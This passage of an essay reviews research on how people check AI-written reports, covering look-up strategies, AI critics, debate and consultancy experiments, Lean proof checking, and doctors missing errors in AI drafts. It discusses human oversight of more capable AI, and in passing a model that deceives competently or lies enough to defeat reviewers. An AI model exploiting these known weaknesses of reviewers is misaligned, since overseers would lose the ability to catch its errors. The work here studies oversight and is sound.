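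Clark and Chalmers support this with cases in which people use objects to think. In Tetris, for example, players have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including choosing the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so Clark and Chalmers count the button press as part of the player's thinking. An official who opens a spreadsheet to check whether a cost is plausible is doing something similar.

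Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it and rarely acts without consulting it, can get at the information easily, and automatically endorses what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Smartphones have since made the Internet much easier to consult, but the requirement of trust is still a problem.

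A reviewer's task is to withhold this kind of trust. Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. On their account, he believes this and walks there. A reviewer who trusted an AI system's output the way Twin Otto trusts his notebook would approve every error in it. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark has argued that people evaluate Google's search results critically, so the results don't work like memories.

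The first reply, from *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, is that automatic endorsement leaves room for some scrutiny, since people sometimes question their own memories too. The second is that a reviewer can trust one source and doubt another. An official may rely on the city's fuel bills much as Otto relies on his notebook, and still be suspicious of the briefing. The objection is therefore strongest when the same AI system writes the text and supplies the facts for checking it.

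For a reviewer, the more practical difference between Otto and Inga is that Otto has to open his notebook. If somebody says the museum is on 51st Street, Inga may notice immediately that the address is wrong, while Otto will find out only if he looks it up. Looking up one address is easy, but a report can contain hundreds of claims to check.

### Twenty checks for 200 claims

Suppose an AI-written report makes 200 claims, one of them false, and a reviewer has time to check 20. A reviewer who picks claims at random will check the false one 10% of the time. Under the signal detection model, a reviewer who starts with the claims that seem most suspicious would need a sensitivity (d') of about 1.5 to check it 60% of the time.

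Reviewers who reach the false claim may still fail to catch it, because a search may turn up nothing useful or sources that disagree. If only 70% of checks show whether the claim is true, the reviewers catch the error 7% and 42% of the time.

Faster look-ups would let both of them check more claims. Here is how often each would catch the error, if the second reviewer's sensitivity stays the same and 70% of checks still settle the matter:

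| Claims checked, of 200 | Chosen at random | Most suspicious first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 42% |
| 40 | 14% | 53% |
| 100 | 35% | 66% |
| 200 | 70% | 70% |

Suspecting which claims are wrong helps a reviewer most when time is short, and makes no difference once the reviewer can check everything. The case for looking things up instead of memorizing them therefore gets stronger as checking gets faster. But speed alone can't help either reviewer catch more than 70% of errors, because they would miss the rest even if they checked them.

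The example also doesn't specify why a reviewer would suspect the false claim. Memorized facts could prompt the reviewer to check it sooner, but so could a rough sense of magnitude, a learned cue or a record of the AI system's past mistakes.

Checking claims can be slow, especially in research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied long AI-written reports that answer scientific questions. They note that a report may contain hundreds of claims and that verifying one can take hours. At two hours each, 20 checks would fill a 40-hour week.

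Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check 40 claims per report, chosen for their importance and risk of error. Each specialist had published research in the field and picked the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers had also hidden some test claims whose correct verdicts they knew, and the specialists, working without an AI checker, got only 60.8% of these right. Most of the test claims contained planted errors, so 60.8% isn't the accuracy to expect on an ordinary report. Still, the result suggests that assuming 70% of checks succeed may be too optimistic for work this difficult.

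### Questions that a search doesn't answer

Looking things up can fail badly when people lack a background in the subject. *GPQA* (Rein, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) contains 448 hard multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes spent per question, answered 34% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognized.

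One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of several energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. Anyone can look up the physical constant needed for the calculation, but they first have to realize that the question is about how a short lifetime makes a state's energy less sharply defined.

The gap between experts and non-experts is larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because GPQA sought questions that people couldn't answer by searching. Its "diamond" subset, 198 questions that developers often use to test AI models, selects for the gap even more directly by including only questions that the experts got right and at most one of three non-experts did.

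GPQA also tests understanding more than memory for facts. The non-experts lacked both the concepts and the facts, so their low score is evidence against replacing expertise with a search engine, but not against the more careful proposal that reviewers learn the concepts and look up the rest. Nobody tested that proposal by teaching the non-experts the concepts and then retesting them.

AI models now do far better than either group. The strongest system that Rein and colleagues tested in 2023, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. The model-testing company Vals AI lists a top score of 95% in *GPQA Diamond* (2026) and has stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores are so high. For questions like these, asking a good model would usually work better than searching the web.

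That doesn't help much if the reviewer has to check the model's answers. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly and a non-expert with a search engine answers 34. If the non-expert replaced the model's answers with their own, they could correct at most five errors and would introduce at least 61 new ones. This is only a rough illustration, since the two scores come from different sets of questions and the non-experts weren't checking an existing answer. But it shows why a reviewer who looks something up and gets a different answer shouldn't assume the AI system is wrong.

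### Searches that make errors more believable

A search can also persuade people that a false claim is true. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles served as the correct answers.

In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged some participants to search online before judging an article. These people were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, participants judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed a false article changed their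 answer to "false or misleading". Searching had a similar effect three to six months after publication, so the delay before fact-checks appear doesn't fully explain the problem.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. It seems mostly to have made them more willing to accept news, with little improvement in their ability to tell true from false.

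Aslett and colleagues think searching can make people believe false articles because of "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable information. Unreliable sites copy one another's stories and use distinctive phrases, so searching for one of those phrases turns up several pages that seem to confirm the story. The fifth experiment recorded people's Google results. Those who saw unreliable sites were more likely than non-searchers to believe false articles, while those who saw only very reliable sites were not. People chose their own search terms, so this comparison wasn't random, but it fits the explanation.

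The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sources. When people entered a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned unreliable results, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

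A reviewer who pastes a sentence from an AI-written report into a search engine may repeat the AI's mistake. If the AI picked up an error from the web, its exact words are likely to bring up the pages the error came from. Searching for "electric bus maintenance costs" is safer than "electric buses halve maintenance costs", because the second query already contains the answer.

Searching sometimes helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the Internet than before, with the average rating for content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. Reviewers may also have better sources than someone reading the news. An official who checks a figure against the city's own fuel bills is unlikely to encounter a data void.

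### How fact-checkers check

Some people are much better at looking things up than others, and a doctorate doesn't guarantee the skill. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites while thinking aloud.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two medical organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians sounds similar but has only a few hundred members, and it split from the Academy because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Scored from 0 to 2 on how well they understood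 the College's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The historians mostly read the article closely, as they would a printed document. The fact-checkers left the page after an average of 32 seconds and opened new browser tabs to see what others said about the organization. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. It is quick and requires no knowledge of pediatrics.

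Looking things up still requires other knowledge. The fact-checkers knew which news outlets were trustworthy and where they stood politically, and that the first search result isn't necessarily the best. They also knew how to phrase a search. When a historian tried to investigate the website minimumwage.com, she typed "minimum wage.com" as two words and got a page of results from the organization behind the site. She gave up and went back to reading the site.

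This is good evidence that method matters, but it doesn't show that method can replace knowledge of the subject. The historians and fact-checkers both knew little about pediatrics, so the study compared only their ways of checking. Wineburg and McGrew mention an earlier study that did compare levels of subject knowledge, in which Lucassen and Schraagen (2011) found that people who knew more about cars were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia.

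Lateral reading also works best when a text has an author or sponsor to investigate. An AI-written report may mix claims from dozens of sources, some unnamed, and knowing which company made the AI system does little to help a reviewer judge any one claim. The reviewer can still use lateral reading to check the sources the report cites.

### Wrong answers from a calculator

A reviewer who looks something up or calculates it still has to notice if the result makes no sense. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019, *When calculators lie*) tested whether students would notice by giving them an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers. They counted a student as suspicious of an answer if the student re-entered the calculation or gave the correct answer instead.

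In the first study, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 minus 1942, and only 21% of the students who used it became suspicious. Only 7% did when it showed 648 instead of 564 for 6,766 divided by 12. These errors are too small for a rough estimate to catch reliably, but other easy checks would expose them. The last digit of 1994 minus 1942 has to be 2, and 648 times 12 is 7,776, not 6,766.

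The second study raised the error to 120%, so the subtraction came to 114. Suspicion rose to 61% on that problem but only to 15% on the division. Some students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, while others had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The realistic wording made students more likely to become suspicious, and an analysis across the studies suggests that the larger error made little difference without that wording. Almost everyone knows that people rarely live to 114, and the wording gave students a reason to use that knowledge.

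In all three studies, students with better numeracy (grasp of mathematical concepts) were more likely to notice the errors. They used the calculator about as often as the others, so using it didn't stop them from applying what they knew. In the third study, LaCour and colleagues offered students a chance to win a gift card for a high score, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the calculator.

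These results fit the idea that people can offload the details if they keep the concepts, but the students weren't assigned to different levels of numeracy, so the more numerate may have differed in other ways. The protection was also modest, since most of the students who used the calculator for the division did not notice even an error of 120%.

### Which errors a look-up can expose

Huang and colleagues group the mistakes in AI-written research reports by the stage at which they arise. Some come from collecting sources, such as invented references. Others come from analysing the sources, such as reversing cause and effect, or from generalizing too far. A look-up can help with errors from every stage, but the later ones tend to demand more understanding of the subject:

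| Error | What the reviewer can look up | Knowledge of the subject needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The title and authors | Almost none |
| Real reference that doesn't support the claim | The cited passage | Enough to understand the passage |
| Wrong figure | A reliable source for the figure | Enough to match the unit, year and definition |
| Missing qualification, such as "in mice" | The original study | Enough to see why the qualification matters |
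| Cause and effect reversed | Studies designed to test the cause | Enough to judge whether the studies do so |
| Error of omission | Nothing that the text mentions | Enough to know what should be there, or a source that lists it |

False citations are the errors best suited to looking up, but someone has to do the search. Seven of Wineburg and McGrew's ten historians commented on the references in the College's article and took them as a sign that it was legitimate. The journals listed were real, but the historians hadn't investigated the organization, and an invented list might have reassured them too.

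Errors of omission are the hardest to catch, because the reviewer has nothing in the text to search for. A standard question can sometimes help. For example, a public relations firm working for the restaurant industry was behind minimumwage.com, but this wasn't disclosed on the site. All ten fact-checkers found this out, compared with six historians and 40% of the students, because they routinely asked who was behind an unfamiliar site. Reviewers can ask that about almost any website, and they can ask what almost any plan leaves out, but an official who knows nothing about electric buses can't answer the second question by rereading a briefing on them.

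The official could instead read another city's account of switching to electric buses before reading the briefing. One of the fact-checkers did something similar with the College's article. He read about the organization for a little over a minute, then returned to the article and stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out". He now recognized it as a way of objecting to programmes that protect gay students, and said he would never have known this from the article alone. By then he remembered the background, but only because he had just looked it up. An official who had just learned about chargers from another city's account might likewise notice that the briefing doesn't mention any.

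## Relying on AI critics, debates and proof checkers

The official could ask a second AI system what the briefing leaves out, instead of reading another city's account. If the reply mentions chargers, the official learns about the gap without having to notice it. The second system could supply a lot of missing knowledge, but it can also be wrong, and a reviewer who lacks the knowledge may be unable to tell.

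### Critics, debates and consultants

Researchers have tested three main ways of giving people an AI adviser.

The simplest of these methods is to use an AI critic. One AI system writes an answer, a second lists the flaws it finds, and the reviewer decides which are real.

A debate starts with a question that has two possible answers. Researchers assign one answer to each of two AI systems, usually copies of the same model. Each system argues for its answer and attacks the other's, often over several rounds, and a human judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They hoped that exposing a falsehood would be easier than defending one, so a judge who would never have found an error alone would recognize it once the opponent pointed it out.

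In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. Most experiments assign the answer at random, so the system argues for the wrong answer half the time. In "open" consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

### What a critic changes

An AI critic weakens the argument that reviewers must memorize facts, because it can raise doubts that reviewers would otherwise need their own knowledge to raise. Reviewers still have to judge whether those doubts are justified.

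Suppose a text of 100 statements contains ten errors, and a critic flags nine of them along with nine correct statements. A reviewer who looks up all 18, at three minutes each, finishes in under an hour, while checking the whole text would take five hours. But a reviewer who can't check them and accepts every criticism will reject nine correct statements along with the nine errors.

Experiments in 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. The organizers of a large AI conference later added AI reviews to their usual process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people credited these reviews with catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but complained that they misread papers and were so long and nitpicking that they created extra work. In *On the limits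 and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Their comments named 260 specific weaknesses in the reviews and 132 strengths, although people may be more likely to comment on faults.

An AI critic may also steer reviewers towards the issues it raises. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a study in which four people who had read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but if it did, they may also have overlooked the problems it missed.

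In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps a judge decide whether a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles are correct. The judges were weaker AI models, not people. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution, and hardly more likely to reject a correct one. In the other two pairings, it made no clear difference. The critics in those pairings were about as bad as the judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion.

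The useful critics gave the judge something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. A person who could never have found that input can still run the program on it and see what happens. An official told that "the cost estimate seems optimistic" has no similar test to run. People may behave differently from AI judges, but they can also mistake an accusation for evidence.

### Two experiments in which debate helped

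In early experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to relevant sources advised the judges, who could question them over three rounds.

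Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both groups. Consultancy left overall accuracy almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after), but it made the mainstream judges less accurate, largely because consultants arguing for wrong answers talked them out of correct ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technical developments that require expertise and that most people know little about. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that it merely supported exploratory research. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to pick the false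 statement. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief of this kind.

The judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but the benefit may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would also have improved its score. The fairer comparison is between the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%. The study collected 507 decisions across five arrangements, or about 100 each, and a nine-point gap between groups that small could easily be due to chance.

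Judges who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level of confidence. Combining judges' votes raised the accuracy of group decisions from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing a debate after reading it brought no further improvement. An office that uses debates might therefore do better to collect several reviewers' verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

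### An experiment in which it didn't

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In both experiments, the AI system was right about 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban, so few participants could rely on what they already knew.

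In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Average accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting whatever the model said. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two-sided arguments did help when the model was wrong.

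Some people caught the model's mistakes without knowing the subject. In 72 conversations, the model's original answer was wrong but the participant ended up right. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply switched to the correct answer and argued for it. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

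The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer first, and half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check it. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

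After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. They may have found support for one claim and taken it as support for the conclusion. Similarly, an official who confirms that electric buses need less upkeep might trust the whole briefing more, although upkeep has no bearing on the missing chargers.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the AI answers may have held back the best researchers while helping the worst.

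### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the adviser was right. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues made their consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting the consultant could not help on average. Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with an adviser that was right three times out of four, a much harder baseline to beat.

The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. Here they are split by whether the consultant was right:

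| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the true answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the false answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

If judges had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would have been 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 72%, slightly better than with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because judges might trust a better consultant more, but it suggests that the choice of baseline could explain much of why one study's results favour debate and the other's don't.

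The study by Carro and colleagues shows the same problem more starkly. Five AI models got between 85% and 93% of its questions right with no debate. Human judges who had read a debate got 58% right, so someone who only wanted correct answers would have done far better to accept a model's answer.

But reviewers are needed for the cases in which the AI system is wrong, so a person who believes everything is no use as one. In those cases, arguments for both sides helped even in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A random consultant is a poor model of ordinary AI advice but a reasonable way to test whether people can resist bad advice. The studies partly address different questions.

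Judges' prior knowledge also matters. In a 2022 experiment, people working with an AI model outperformed both the model and unassisted people, which seemed to show that they could question it effectively. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If so, the benefit came from facts that the participants had memorized and the model lacked, and such facts become fewer as models improve.

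The debates also differed in quality. The COVID-19 debaters could cite sources and answer their opponents, whereas the first confirmation bias experiment gave participants two fixed arguments written by a weak model. The lack of rebuttals may not explain the weaker result, since Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to AI judges.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

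*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested what an AI assistant should show human fact-checkers. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical person. But people were more accurate than the checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

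The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the checker's output. People relied too much on the checker when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning and evidence or a confidence score. On the 280 difficult sentences, those who saw the verdict, reasoning and evidence were right 86% of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

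Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the difficult sentences that the checker had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, accuracy was not clearly different (64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them). Showing two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

A reviewer could ask an AI system for relevant passages instead of a verdict. The passages supply facts the reviewer doesn't know, but the reviewer still needs enough background to understand them and decide what they imply.

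In a later round, the same pool of people had become more practised and scored 82.7% without help on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it.

Two further studies showed people several possible answers to make them compare the options. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. Accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong.

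Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger study with 416 people and 3,957 items, including tests of whether an AI system was lying or about to do something unsafe. When people worked without help, the majority view was right on 36.7% of the items that the model got wrong. When they saw up to three candidate answers from the model, this fell to 20.6%. The researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden the model's confidence, so people can't simply have followed its ranking. On lie-detection items where the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who picked a candidate picked the right one.

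Shi and colleagues caution that they were comparing conditions, not running a controlled experiment. Still, their results suggest that reviewers are valuable when they judge independently, because people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes. Advice can make the reviewer's mistakes more like the adviser's, which reduces the benefit of having both.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics offers the clearest case in which a person can rely on a machine and need little knowledge. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. It works like this:

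1. A person or an AI system translates the theorem into Lean's language, using precise definitions of every term.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Reviewers don't have to weigh the kernel's result as they would a critic's opinion, and the result doesn't depend on whether the proof's author was brilliant, careless or dishonest. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the certificate moves trust from the model to the kernel. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the right one.

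In September 2026, OpenAI used this method on one of the most famous problems in mathematics: whether a smoothly flowing fluid that obeys the Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point at which it begins to flow infinitely fast. OpenAI's system proved that singularities can develop. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

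A reviewer can trust that the theorem follows from its definitions without reading those messages or knowing how to solve a differential equation, but someone has to know what the theorem should say. The prize version of the problem concerns a fluid in unlimited space and requires any outside force on the fluid to be smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already devised a way to produce singularities, but the force it required wasn't smooth enough for the prize. If the Lean statement had left out the smoothness condition, the kernel could have accepted a proof that didn't solve the prize problem. Only a reader who knew that the condition belonged there would have noticed the omission.

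People can also disagree about whether a correctly written statement captures the original question, and Lean can't help with this because it concerns what mathematicians meant. OpenAI says that its theorem establishes two of the statements in the official description of the Navier-Stokes problem, but that it won't claim the $1 million prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identifies the use of an outside force as the central issue. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see the problem solved.

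The same limit applies to software. A bank could prove that its program never lets a customer withdraw more than the balance, but the proof won't show that the bank forgot to require a password. A reader's comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, makes this point but adds that when proofs are easier to produce, it is easier to revise a statement and try again.

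### Ordinary proofs and models

Most mathematical arguments are still written in ordinary language, so a reader has to decide whether each step is valid or merely plausible. Osano calls this an unbounded check, meaning that it takes nearly as much competence as doing the work. Undergraduates are often bad at it. In research he cites, students sometimes judged whether an argument proved a theorem by its format, symbols or apparent authority instead of its logic.

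Some evidence supports this argument, but it isn't a measured law. Some of the Shanghai students located an error that they couldn't correct, so checking can be easier than doing. But even great expertise doesn't make ordinary checking reliable. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had one of his own results formalized in Lean to convince himself it was correct.

Mathematical models are harder to check than proofs, because a model can be mathematically correct and still describe the world badly. Suppose an AI-written forecast assumes bus ridership will grow by 5% a year for 50 years, which would make it more than 11 times as high as it is now. An official who knows the city's population can see that this is absurd without any advanced mathematics. But if the AI system then predicts that ridership will gradually level off, the official has to judge when that will happen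 and at what level, which depends on housing, fares and competing forms of transport. A proof checker could confirm the calculations in both forecasts, but that wouldn't help the official choose between them.

Osano concludes that students should delegate to AI only work they can verify themselves. For modelling, that may be little more than the work they could have done unaided. An official can also send the forecast to someone who builds transport models.

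## How experts and non-experts do when they review AI output

Specialists usually catch more AI errors than beginners do, but in several experiments they still missed most of them. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they fail to catch the errors.

Some reviewers miss errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them. Others have the knowledge but don't use it, because they hardly look at the output or trust it more than themselves. Teaching facts won't help reviewers who already know them, and warning people to be careful won't help if they lack the knowledge. The share of errors caught doesn't show which problem a reviewer has, so researchers also have to find out what reviewers know, for example by having them answer before they see the AI system's answer, testing them afterwards, or giving them the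 necessary facts.

### Skin diagnoses by the public and by doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the public and doctors responded very differently to wrong AI advice. The researchers gave 623 people without medical training a short tutorial, then asked them whether the mole in each of 12 pictures was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI system diagnosed ten of the moles correctly and two incorrectly.

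Participants who made up their own minds first got 69.7% right alone and 75.8% after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The effect depended on whether the AI was right and on what accompanied its diagnosis. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| What accompanied the diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of the areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 |
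| Similar pictures with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI system whether or not it was right. This raised overall accuracy because the system was right five times out of six. On these figures, the written advice would have lowered overall accuracy if the system had been right less than about 61% of the time.

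The explanations misled people partly because of how the researchers produced them. One AI model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave that diagnosis to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, and asked for visible signs to support it. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited a mismatch between the two halves of the mole, which is a real warning sign. The signs cited were rarely invented, but they were often unclear or only partly present. A beginner who has just learned that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical can easily see asymmetry once an explanation mentions it.

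The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of typing the three most likely diagnoses for each picture, with hundreds of conditions to choose from. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% with it. Wrong AI diagnoses barely changed their accuracy, whatever type of explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports the lead author's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while other people use the explanation to form an opinion.

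That may be true, but these results are weak evidence for it. A wrong suggestion can lower people's accuracy only if they would otherwise have been right. These doctors seldom were, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11 or 12 points, compared with about 70 for the public. Steady accuracy also doesn't mean the doctors caught the AI's errors. If they did about as badly on those pictures as on the others, almost nine in ten of their final answers were still wrong.

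Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, so the two groups can be compared directly. More of the students than the doctors were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was. Participants with more expertise in skin disease were less often deferential. However, this measure doesn't separate trusting the AI too much from not knowing the diagnosis. There were hundreds of possible diagnoses, and a student who ignored the AI's wrong answer and typed a different wrong one would still count as deferential.

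Written explanations didn't make the doctors more accurate. Accuracy rose by about 26 points among those who saw only a diagnosis and a confidence score, and by about 18 among those who saw a written explanation, although this difference could be due to chance. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which could help a reviewer decide when to ask a colleague.

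Some participants saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Among doctors who got written explanations, this raised the share who deferred to the AI by 19 percentage points. But the researchers had divided 153 doctors among eight groups of about 19, so the increase is about four doctors. Average accuracy was about the same in either order.

### Draft replies to patients

Doctors did badly in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, even though the work was part of their ordinary job. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each error was missed by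 at least 13 of the 20 doctors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. Two were factual: a misspelled drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were mainly errors of omission. One reply missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The other treated a child's illness as a stomach bug despite textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged that reply.

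A doctor can look up a drug name or a vaccination schedule, but has to recognize diabetic ketoacidosis from the patient's message. But at least 65% of the doctors missed the factual errors too, so being able to look up the facts was not enough. Four errors are too few to show which kind is harder to catch.

The study didn't test the doctors' knowledge or have them answer the same messages without a draft, so it can't show how many errors they missed through ignorance. Most family doctors presumably know the warning signs of a blood clot, but some in the study may not have known that the vaccination guidance had changed.

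For each wrong draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged, and at least 65% left the error in. So at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and still missed the error. They had read at least part of the draft, so a habit of clicking "send" can't explain every miss. They may have been concentrating on something else, such as the tone.

Ninety percent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. Most of the drafts were fine, which makes it easy to stop looking for errors. A good AI system would make errors in fewer than four of 18 drafts, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when they are rarer.

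The results may differ from those of the skin study partly because the tasks were different. Doctors in the skin study had to name a diagnosis themselves, which made them think about what was wrong with the patient. A doctor who is given a finished reply can complete the review by checking only whether it reads well.

### What experience protects against

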